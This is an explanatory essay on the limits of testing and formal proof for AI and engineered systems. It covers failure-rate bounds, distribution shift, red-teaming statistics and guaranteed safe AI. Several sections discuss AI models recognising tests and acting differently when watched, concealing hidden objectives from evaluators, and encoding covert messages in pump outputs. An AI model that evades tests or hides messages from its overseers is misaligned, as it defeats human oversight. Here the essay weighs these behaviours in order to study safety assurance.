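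A company that updates its cars every few weeks would never accumulate 250 million miles on one version. It can still argue that miles driven on earlier versions count, for example because an update to the route planner didn't change the braking software, or because crash rates have stayed low through dozens of updates. These arguments are sensible, but each adds an assumption about the update, and the company should state that assumption next to the mileage.

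Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a clean run, though less obviously. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the software, each with a true failure rate of 0.0003, and gives each version 10,000 fresh tests. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. The chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean run is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and the team will naturally release that version and report its clean record. To keep 95 per cent confidence over 20 attempts, the team can allow each attempt only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing by luck. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tests from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

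Reusing the same tests is worse, and no such correction fixes it. If engineers adjust the software until it passes a fixed set of 10,000 scenarios, it will pass them however often it fails in others. The same happens when developers train an AI model on the questions used to test it, or choose between versions by their scores on those questions. The usual remedy is to keep a separate set of tests that no developer sees, run it once on the version for release, and replace it if the result leads to further changes.

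## Applying test results to conditions that were not tested

Even a set of tests that no developer has seen can contain the wrong mix of situations. The braking car passed 10,000 emergency stops, which put the 95 per cent confidence bound on its failure rate at 0.0003. Suppose 200 of those stops, or 2 per cent, were on wet roads, and the company wants to sell the car in a city where 30 per cent of emergency stops happen in the wet. The bound applies when 2 per cent of stops are wet, so the engineers need another calculation and another assumption to get a bound for the city.

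### Two bounds for a changed mix

*P*(*k*) is the share of stops of kind *k* in the tests, *Q*(*k*) is their share in use, and *f*(*k*) is the chance that the car fails a stop of that kind. The overall failure rate is Σ *P*(*k*)*f*(*k*) in the tests and Σ *Q*(*k*)*f*(*k*) in use.

The *density ratio* *Q*(*k*)/*P*(*k*) is 0.30/0.02 = 15 for wet stops and 0.70/0.98, or about 0.7, for dry ones. No kind of stop is more than 15 times as common in the city as in the tests, so the failure rate can't be more than 15 times as high:

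*failure rate in use ≤ 15 × 0.0003 = 0.0045*

A car that fails 1.5 per cent of wet stops and no dry ones would have a failure rate of 0.02 × 0.015 = 0.0003 in the test, where 2 per cent of stops are wet. In the city, where 30 per cent are wet, its failure rate would be 0.30 × 0.015 = 0.0045. A fleet that makes a million emergency stops a year could therefore have 4,500 failures instead of 300. This estimate isn't excessively cautious, because such a car would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure.

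The other common bound uses the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any set of situations:

*D = ½ Σ |Q(k) − P(k)| = ½ × (0.28 + 0.28) = 0.28*

The share of wet stops is 28 percentage points higher in the city than in the test mix. At worst, the car fails on all of these additional wet stops, so its failure rate in use is at most 0.0003 + 0.28 = 0.2803. This bound is too high to justify buying the brakes. It is so high because the calculation doesn't use the 200 wet stops that the car passed.

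Total variation works better than the density ratio when only a small share of real conditions was missing from the tests. If one stop in 100,000 happens on spilled oil and the tests included none, the density ratio is infinite, but total variation adds only 0.00001 to the bound on the failure probability.

Both bounds hold only if each kind of stop has the same failure rate in use as in the tests. If all 200 wet test stops were in light drizzle on new tyres, the car's record on them may be a poor guide to how it stops in a storm on worn tyres. The engineers can split "wet" into finer kinds, but then each kind has fewer tests. If wet roads with worn tyres make up 0.1 per cent of the test stops and 10 per cent of the stops in use, the ratio of the share in use to the share in tests is 100, and the bound rises to 0.03.

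When the car has passed every test, there is a handy shortcut. Let *n*(*k*) be the number of tests of kind *k*:

*failure rate in use ≤ 3 × the largest value of Q(k)/n(k)*

For wet stops, this gives a bound of 3 × 0.30/200 = 0.0045, as before. More dry stops would not lower it. If 3,000 of the 10,000 test stops were wet, the bound would return to 0.0003.

The shortcut gives no useful bound for a kind of stop that nobody tested. If 1 per cent of emergency stops in the city happen on ice and the tests included none, the results are compatible with a car that always crashes on ice. The tests alone can't bring the overall bound below 0.01, and including the wet stops raises it to 0.0145. Only other evidence, such as braking trials on ice, could show whether the car does better.

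### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Although engineers can count wet roads, they can't sort camera images into a few kinds. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied this harder case in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They considered a classifier trained in one set of conditions (the source) and used in another (the target), such as a spam filter trained on some people's mail and then given to a new user. In the car, the classifier could be a network that labels each image "obstacle" or "clear", trained and tested in a dry city and used in a rainy one.

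Their first theorem uses total variation, defined as twice the usual distance, so it would add 0.56 for the braking car. The second and better-known one covers every classifier *h* in a chosen class *H*. With probability at least 1 − δ:

*ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′) + λ*

The left-hand side is the error rate in the target conditions. The terms on the right are:

| Term | What it measures | What an engineer needs to estimate it |
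|---|---|---|
| ε_S(*h*) | The classifier's error rate in the dry city | Labelled images from the dry city |
| ½ *d̂* | The largest change, from one city's images to the other's, in how often any two classifiers in *H* disagree | Unlabelled images from both cities |
| The square-root term | An allowance for estimating that change from only *m′* images per city | The number of images, and *d*, a measure of how flexible the class *H* is |
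| λ | The lowest total error, adding both cities together, that any single classifier in *H* could achieve | Labelled images from both cities |

Engineers cannot estimate the last term, λ, without labelled data from the new conditions, however much unlabelled data they collect. Suppose a small white shape on the road is nearly always a plastic bag in one city and a sleeping dog in the other. If the images look the same, the second term is small, but λ is large because no classifier can be right in both cities.

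The square-root term is also a serious obstacle. With *d* = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 images from each city, it is 0.2, and reducing it to 0.0003 would take about 93 billion images per city. Large neural networks are far more flexible than a model with *d* = 10, which makes the term larger still.

The theorem is a poor tool for certifying brakes. An engineer with enough labelled images from the rainy city to estimate λ could test the network on them directly. Ben-David and colleagues designed the theorem to study when training in one place helps in another. For a safety claim, it is more useful as a list of what can go wrong.

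### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The alternative is to assume that the problem behind λ doesn't arise. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound with a much simpler form:

*error in use ≤ error in tests + ρ × L*

Here ρ limits how far situations move on average between testing and use (the *Wasserstein distance*), and *L* limits how fast the error can grow as a situation changes. For the braking car, one could describe each stop by the deceleration the road allows, 8 m/s² when dry and 4 m/s² when wet. If the share of wet stops rises from 2 to 30 per cent, 28 per cent of stops change by 4 m/s², which averages 1.12 m/s² over all stops. If the chance of failure rises by at most 0.001 for each m/s² of deceleration lost, the failure rate in the city is at most 0.0003 + 0.00112, or about 0.0014. This bound is tighter than 0.0045,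 provided that someone can justify the figure of 0.001.

Gokavarapu and colleagues state four assumptions, which they call "the price of certifiability":

1. The same situation has the same right answer in use as in the tests, or at least the same chance of each answer.
2. The average move is at most ρ. Engineers either choose ρ as a design limit or estimate it from data with a stated confidence.
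3. The penalty for a wrong output changes gradually with the output.
4. The network's output changes gradually with its input, and someone has a proven limit on how fast. A neural-network verifier can supply such a limit.

The first assumption serves the same purpose as λ. In the paper's example of what can happen without it, the inputs barely change, but every correct label flips from 0 to 1 and the error rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

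The theorem also requires the right answer to change gradually, a fifth assumption that the paper doesn't state. Suppose a program predicts whether the car, travelling at 20 m/s, will stop before an obstacle 40 m ahead, which takes a deceleration of at least 6.7 m/s². A program that always answers "yes" is right every time on roads that allow 7 m/s² and wrong every time on roads that allow only 6.5 m/s². Its output never changes, so *L* = 0, and the formula gives an error of zero on the second set of roads even though all four stated assumptions hold.

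Collisions tend to start abruptly once conditions cross a threshold, so an auditor who receives a certificate of this kind should ask how the outcome changes with the conditions, as well as how the network's output changes.

### Equal scores, different networks

The calculations so far concern one fixed system, but machine learning teams often retrain a network by the same recipe, get the same test score, and treat the new network as equivalent to the old one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed why this can go wrong. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

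In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, which differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photos, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos did not clearly predict its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, was more accurate on both kinds of photo, but its copies also varied more in accuracy on damaged photos.

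The researchers found the same thing in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The results of ten copies of the system varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the unfamiliar one.

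The copies of the network got worse by different amounts because the ordinary test data didn't determine how each would treat pixelated photos or an unfamiliar camera, which left the outcome to chance. If the new conditions were simply harder, every copy would have got worse by about the same amount. The classifiers are now obsolete and the exact spreads are only of historical interest, but it still makes sense to run stress tests on the version that people will use instead of relying on results from other copies, and doing so takes little effort.

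### When users, tools and settings change

With a general AI model, such as a chatbot that can use other software, engineers don't have a list of the kinds of situation it will face. After testing, people write prompts that nobody tried, developers connect the model to email or a payment system, and the company updates it. A new group of users changes how often each kind of situation occurs, which engineers can correct for if they know the new frequencies. A new tool creates a kind of situation with no tests at all. After an update, engineers have to start counting tests again from zero.

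Companies look for dangerous behaviour by *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make an AI model do something harmful. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), changing the kind of risk named in the testers' instructions shifted the harms they elicited about as much as changing the model did. A report of few harms therefore partly reflects the instructions, and readers can't interpret it without knowing what the testers were told to look for.

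Changing a single setting can also make a test result unreliable. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 Korean prompts designed to get harmful answers from a language model. The prompts succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time when the model answered directly and more often when it reasoned at length first, so a customer who switches on the reasoning mode can't rely on the 12.1 per cent figure.

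Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the sets scored about 0.18 against one another but only about 0.06 against the user queries. Kaur cautions that the queries came from ordinary users, and harmful prompts are supposed to differ from those. It matters more whether the sets resemble the prompts of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts to compare them with.

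### AI models that recognise a test

Unlike a wet road, an AI model might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. It could behave better than usual because it expects to be judged, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI model can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a task done or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

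The 12 AI models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest. Questions that work well for one AI model can work barely better than chance for another.

These numbers measure what AI models can do when asked directly. They don't show how often the models consider the question unprompted, or whether they then act differently. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not match any company's traffic. The method also relies on the models answering honestly.

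Other researchers have counted how often AI models mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts are a lower limit, since an AI model can recognise a test without saying so. There is also some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, because safety-related behaviour changed in several studies when researchers strengthened or weakened the internal activity linked to recognition.

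The bounds require that a request has the same chance of a bad outcome in a test as in use. If the AI model can tell the two apart, testing and use may be different kinds of situation, and all the results come from testing. This is a worse problem for the bounds than a change in the mix of requests.

Tests still provide some evidence if an AI model recognises only some of them as tests. Suppose an AI model passes 10,000 tests, recognises 80 per cent of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 2,000 tests show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the bound is 3/2,000 = 0.0015 instead of 0.0003. At 99 per cent recognition, the bound would be 0.03. Nobody can yet determine these percentages for a real AI model, because an AUROC is not a recognition rate and does not measure how the AI model behaves after recognising a test.

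### What a clean red-team result supports

Leave recognition aside for a moment and suppose that the test prompts do represent use. Kaur works out how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The method compares two hypotheses, a harm rate *p* and half that rate, and asks how likely *n* harmless answers are under each:

*likelihood ratio = ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ*

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1 per cent, the ratio is about 0.07, so a reader who began with even odds should give the higher rate only a 7 per cent chance after a clean result. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance is still 43 per cent. If the harm occurs once in 10,000 answers, a clean result barely changes the odds.

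Turned round, the formula gives the number of harmless answers needed for each claim:

| Claim | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An AI model with this harm rate would have under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
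| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The eight public test sets that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. The largest supports every claim in the first column, one in the second and none in the other two. Real test sets also provide less evidence than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on a template. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a template, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent prompts.

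Each attempt by a skilled attacker can provide far more evidence than a single prompt. Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe AI models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then raises the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 prompts would for a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, even five failures would raise the odds by a factor of less than 8. Kaur invented these percentages as illustrations. Real ones are hard to get because a company would have to try the attack on an AI model known to be unsafe, and almost no companies publish such results.

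Kaur's arithmetic is correct, but two of the conclusions need care. The paper says that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. But a 1 per cent harm rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts on average, so a single failure, like a clean result, favours the lower rate of 0.5 per cent. Even that rate may be far too high to be acceptable.

The other conclusion is that no feasible set of prompts can shift the odds by even a factor of 2 for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. That figure depends on Kaur's assumption that 100,000 prompts is the practical maximum, and automated testing may well go higher. It also applies only to pass-or-fail results. Testers who measure how close each prompt came to eliciting harm can extrapolate from the prompts that came closest.

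The most important limit applies however many prompts are tested. Kaur points out that harmless answers to test prompts place no upper limit on harm in use unless someone adds an assumption that links the two. All the harm could come from prompts that are common in use but nearly absent from the tests. This is the same problem as with ice, except that nobody knows what these prompts look like or how common they are.

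### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu (2026) argue more broadly that governments have begun to ask for evidence that no such test can provide. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. For each, they compared the access to an AI model that the framework's accepted evidence seems to require with the access that outside testers usually get, and they call the difference the *audit gap*. They call an assurance *fragile* if outsiders can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong type for the claim.

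Their central argument runs:

1. Some frameworks presuppose that a developer can show the absence of hidden objectives or of a tendency to escape control.
2. Tests and red-teaming record only what an AI model does while someone tests it.
3. An AI model that hides an objective throughout the tests leaves the same record as one that has no such objective.
4. So no such record can show that the objective is absent.

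The first step is the least secure, because Seth and Sankarapu read the original legal text of only four of the 21 documents and because deciding what access a law presupposes takes some judgement. For example, a law that requires a company to document its risk management may not require proof of absence.

The third step is logically valid, but it requires concealment that never fails. An AI model that fails to recognise one test in five has 2,000 chances in 10,000 tests to reveal what it is hiding. Testing is therefore evidence against concealment unless the concealment is perfect. If newer AI models keep getting better at recognising tests, the argument will get stronger.

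Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the network, for example from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. But the researchers who built those probes tested them on chosen scenarios, so anyone who relies on one in use needs the same kind of linking assumption. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a version of this objection is the strongest one against them. They ask for three separate lines of internal evidence that agree, and if that can't be made reproducible, they want governments to demand narrower claims.

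Red-teaming is still useful, and neither paper says otherwise. If testers can reproduce a harmful answer, that proves the AI model can give it, whatever the prompts were. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a capability is present and to establish bounds on bias and robustness.

Decisions also rarely require certainty. Kaur ties the evidence required to how much harm a mistake would do. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay should want the odds to shift by a factor of 100. That takes 915 harmless answers for a harm that occurs once in 100 answers, and 92,097 for one that occurs once in 10,000. Weaker evidence is enough for a trial with a few hundred users and a way to shut it down, because a mistake there would do less harm.

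### Working through a test report

Take an AI assistant that handles email. It passed 10,000 test tasks without a harmful action, so its bound for the test mix is 0.0003. A reader who wants to know what this means for an office can proceed in three steps:

1. List the differences between the tests and the office, including the users, the requests, the tools, the settings and the version of the AI model.
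2. Where both shares are known and the assistant has no obvious reason to behave differently, weight the results.
3. Name everything else as untested, with its frequency in use if anyone knows it.

| Difference | In the tests | In the office | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from strangers | 500 tasks (5%) | 40% of tasks | Weight: 3 × 0.40/500 = 0.0024 |
| Payments | None | 3% of tasks | Untested: add 0.03 |
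| Attackers | Hired testers with written instructions | Unknown, and they adapt | Untested, frequency unknown |
| Version | The March version | The September version | Untested until someone reruns the tests |
| Signs of a test | Invented names, tidy requests | Real correspondence | Untested, effect unknown |

The first two rows give a bound of 0.0324, nearly all of it from payments. The office can switch the payment tool off or ask for 300 payment tests. If the assistant passes them all, payments contribute at most 3 × 0.03/300 = 0.0003, and the overall bound falls back to 0.0024 by the shortcut for clean runs. That bound still assumes that the last three rows make no difference, so anyone who quotes it should also list those rows.

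## Deciding what to prove about an AI system that acts in the open world

More tests could settle the payments row in the office's report, but no number of tests gives a bound on attackers who adapt. Some researchers would therefore ask for a proof before anyone lets a powerful AI system act. The best-known proposal of this kind is *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

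- a *world model*, which predicts what the AI system's actions do to its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which checks the system or its proposed actions against the specification, within the world model, and issues a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

The proposal includes a world model because a proof about outputs alone, like the ACAS Xu theorems, establishes little about whether those outputs cause harm. It doesn't depend on how engineers built the AI system or whether anyone understands it. An untrusted system can suggest an action, and a much simpler program can allow or block it.

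Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Very ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited in full | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification | A panel of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
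| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated attacks guided by the AI system's internal states | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier close to the last column, but they accept lower grades for the world model and the specification. A single system can also mix grades, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

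### A tank in the rain

Suppose an AI system runs the pumps at a waterworks. An open tank holds 100 m³ of water and now contains 80. In the next hour, rain will add between 0 and 10 m³ and a drain will remove between 2 and 5, all at steady rates. The specification is that the tank doesn't overflow. When the AI system proposes to pump in *x* m³, a separate checker assumes the most rain and the least drainage:

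*80 + x + 10 − 2 ≤ 100*

It therefore approves any *x* up to 12. The checker doesn't forecast the rain. Its world model is a set of possibilities, and the proof covers all of them. If the AI system pumps in 12 m³, the hour could go as follows:

| Actual rain | Actual drainage | Within the modelled set? | Level after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m³ | 3 m³ | Yes | 96 m³ |
| 10 m³ | 2 m³ | Yes | 100 m³, exactly full |
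| 7 m³ | 0, because the drain is blocked | No | 99 m³ |
| 25 m³ | 2 m³ | No | 115 m³, so 15 m³ spill |

The guarantee lapses in the last two rows. With the blocked drain the tank stays dry on the outside anyway, but only by luck.

Engineers may not know which limit on rainfall is right. They can then keep several world models and give each a probability. Suppose they put 90 per cent on a limit of 10 m³ an hour, 9 per cent on 15 and 1 per cent on 25:

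| Rain that the plan allows for | Most that the AI system may pump in | Chance of an overflow, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m³ | 12 m³ | 10% |
| 15 m³ | 7 m³ | 1% |
| 25 m³ | Nothing; it must let out 3 m³ | 0, if one of the three models is right |

Each increase in caution leaves the waterworks with less water, and in the last row it can't fill its tank at all. None of the models includes a cloudburst of 40 m³, so the zero doesn't apply to one.

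According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the whole world model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps, a year has 8,760 steps. The guaranteed probability of safety for the year is then 99.1 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 0.016 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε must also be justified. By the zero-failure bound, supporting one in a million from records alone would take 3 million hours of weather with no exception, or about 342 years.

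Proving one hour at a time helps because the weather has less time to change unexpectedly. But a plan can be safe for an hour and still lead to an overflow later. Suppose the tank has an emergency gate that takes an hour to open and then lets out 20 m³ an hour. If the tank is full when the operators start to open the gate, up to 8 m³ can spill before it opens. The checker should therefore approve only plans that leave the level at 92 m³ or below, which cuts *x* from 12 to 4. It then has to show only that the gate can still prevent an overflow after the coming hour, without proving anything about next week.

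### Missing rules and rough measurements

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that this extends far beyond waterworks. He argues that biology and society have no complete set of rules to write into a world model, and that nobody can measure the starting state of a body or a city well enough to predict what it will do. In his view, the proposal promises far more than the calculations structural engineers use for bridges and buildings.

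Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers that a world model has to be right but not precise. "Between 0 and 10 m³ of rain" is imprecise, but it was enough for the proof. The checker can handle rough measurements in the same way. If the tank's gauge can be off by 2 m³ in either direction, the checker assumes 82 m³ instead of 80 and approves up to 10 m³ instead of 12.

This works as long as the errors stay small. In a chaotic system they grow, and an error that doubles every two days is about 33,000 times as large after a month. The range of possible outcomes then includes nearly everything, and almost no action can be proved safe across all of it. So Dickson's point about initial conditions is strongest over long periods, and weak for a checker that predicts an hour ahead.

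Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests building systems that engineers can prove things about, instead of trying to prove things about whatever already exists. With the physicist Max Tegmark, he has proposed hardware whose sensors, memory and processors each come with a proof based on physics, so that larger machines can inherit the guarantees. That is a good plan for a chip or a lock, but it doesn't help with rivers, immune systems or pedestrians, because nobody designed them.

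The two sides disagree most concretely about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, objected in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that we could prove something cruder, such as that a machine will refuse any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. Biologists would then need to study pairs of proteins rather than simulate a whole body, though the rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

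The cruder rule is an improvement, but it still depends on a claim about the world, that biologists can reliably predict which proteins let a virus into cells. The rule also leaves out harm by other routes, so it would allow a virus that destroys wheat.

Human behaviour is harder still to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating it like the rain, as a set of things that someone might do. The braking car needs 3 s to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road. A pedestrian jogging at 3 m/s could cover 9 m in that time, so the car would have to treat anyone within 9 m of its path as a possible obstacle. It could hardly ever pass a pavement at that speed. At 5 m/s it stops in about 1.1 s, and the distance shrinks to 3.4 m. A company could build a car that drove this slowly near people, but few passengers would want to use it.

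The method doesn't work for chatbots. Somebody could react to almost any message by doing something harmful, so a checker that covered every possible reaction would block almost every message. Ammann accepts this and doesn't recommend the method for chatbots. She expects it to suit electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is better and individual quirks tend to average out.

Some specialists are more hopeful about language. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented methods to certify properties of AI models, including the risk of catastrophic conversations, and claimed stronger guarantees than red-teaming gives. The two views may be compatible, because one can certify how often a chatbot produces a certain kind of text over a described range of conversations without modelling what readers do with it. But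 one then needs separate evidence about whether the text leads to harm and whether the described conversations represent real ones.

### Checking outputs instead of weights

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of a large AI model. He says that even a few billion parameters are far too many for verification tools, and that rounding errors make verification even harder.

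Defenders of the proposal largely agree, but reply that a checker can examine the output. The tank's checker does one addition and one comparison, however large the AI system that proposed *x*. An AI model that writes software can supply a proof along with the code, as in the recent machine-written proofs, and a small kernel can check the proof.

How much we can prove about the effects of an AI system's output depends on the kind of output. If the output is a volume in cubic metres, one equation can describe its effects. Describing a program's effects inside a computer takes thousands of lines, but people have done it. An email's effects depend on how its reader responds, which no equation describes.

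A harmless-looking output can also have effects that the world model leaves out. If the pumps take whole cubic metres and the checker allows anything from 0 to 12, the AI system has 13 choices every hour. That is about 3.7 bits of information, or 89 bits a day, which it could use to pass a hidden message to anyone who reads the pump records. Defenders suggest requiring a unique answer, such as the largest safe amount. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit an hour. This is easy for the tank but much harder for a program of 10,000 lines, which programmers could write in countless equally correct ways, so engineers might settle for limiting the number of choices.

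### Whether the proof only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds's broadest objection is that every formal method has trouble with the gaps between four levels: the *property* that people want, the *specification* of what the system does, the *implementation* that does it, and *reality*. In his view, guaranteed safe AI doesn't close the last gap, because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on *threat modelling*, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

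Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This is true, though one can write assumptions down without proving anything. For the tank, nearly all the value is in the list of assumptions, since anyone can check the sum. For Signal's encryption, nobody could tell by reading the assumptions whether they were sufficient, so the proof was well worth having. Whether Hatfield-Dodds is right therefore depends on how long the argument from the assumptions to the conclusion is.

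They make two further arguments, which are weaker:

- *Dangerous AI systems would themselves show that good world models are possible.* An AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so people should be able to build accurate world models too. But an attacker needs only one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. A burglar who has found one open window doesn't need to know the rest of the house. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit.
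- *If no world model is good enough, no method can ensure safety.* This is reasonable if "ensure" means guarantee. Methods that promise less, such as a limited trial with a way to stop it, can get by with a much worse picture of the world.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to produce verified software, but he doesn't accept it as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He thinks that machine learning will outperform ordinary software at many tasks, and that a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop that carries out the advice. Ammann presents the approach as a way to contain powerful AI systems and use them for well-understood tasks, and doesn't claim that it is such a substitute.

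### Rice's theorem

People sometimes dismiss all of this by citing Rice's theorem. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program will ever open the tank's valve fully. Take any program *P* and write a new program that runs *P*, without letting it touch the valve, and then opens the valve fully. The new program opens the valve if and only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

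The theorem is about *all* programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program, and engineers have done so for compilers and operating systems. Omohundro's advice to design for provability applies here. If a checker can't establish that a program is safe, the engineers reject it and write a clearer one. They lose some programs that were in fact safe, but this is rarely a great loss.

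Even if Rice's theorem were false and a machine could answer every question about every program, it couldn't determine whether the road is wet, because the road isn't a program. The machine could check everything in the braking car's theorem, but if the engineers had left rain out of their model, the result might not hold on a wet road.

A world model can also be inadequate when computability is not a problem. The tank's proof is a single line of arithmetic, yet 25 m³ of rain makes its conclusion false. A safety claim can therefore be subject to either limit without the other, and progress in automated proof only makes proofs easier to find.

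### Safeguarded AI and the move towards software

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas with a public plan. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", much like the tank's checker.

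The plan has since changed for two reasons, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a revised thesis that Ammann, the programme's director, wrote in May. AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The tooling work is fully funded, some money for applications was still unallocated in May, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

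Neither reason is that world models of physical systems proved impossible, and the thesis still lists energy networks, medical devices and water operations as possible applications. But the work starts with software, which fits the critics' expectations. An earlier American defence programme, HACMS, had already shown that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. For climate and epidemic models, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Brian Cantwell Smith asked for almost exactly this change of name in 1985.

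One project under ARIA's cybersecurity call shows that current proof efforts target low-level software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, which aims to build software for running language models and to give that software machine-checked guarantees. Several customers' queries often share one graphics processor, and a fault could let one customer see another's data or shut everyone out. The guarantees would cover the software that serves the model, regardless of what the model writes.

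For AI agents that plan and act, the research is less mature. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found no approach that met all five of its aims:

- *soundness*: it approves nothing that breaks the rules;
- *completeness*: it rejects nothing that obeys them;
- *scalability*: it copes with systems of realistic size;
- *semantic grounding*: its formal terms match what they are supposed to mean in the world;
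- *utility preservation*: the agent can still do its job.

In the tank example, these aims conflict because the more rain the checker allows for, the less water the waterworks gets. The review also found that when AI models translate ordinary language into formal rules, the rules are usually well formed but often mean the wrong thing. Even a flawless proof based on such a rule can give false assurance. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most of the individual unsafe actions did not reliably lead to tasks that ended safely. Two newer benchmarks showed a similar pattern, but the finding still rests mainly on that study.

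Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber argued in *Provably Safe AI* that people should prepare for AI tools that turn a list of requirements into verified software in an afternoon. Judging by the recent software proofs, that was a good prediction about proving, but the supply of correct requirements has not grown comparably.

### What to prove, from memory to harm

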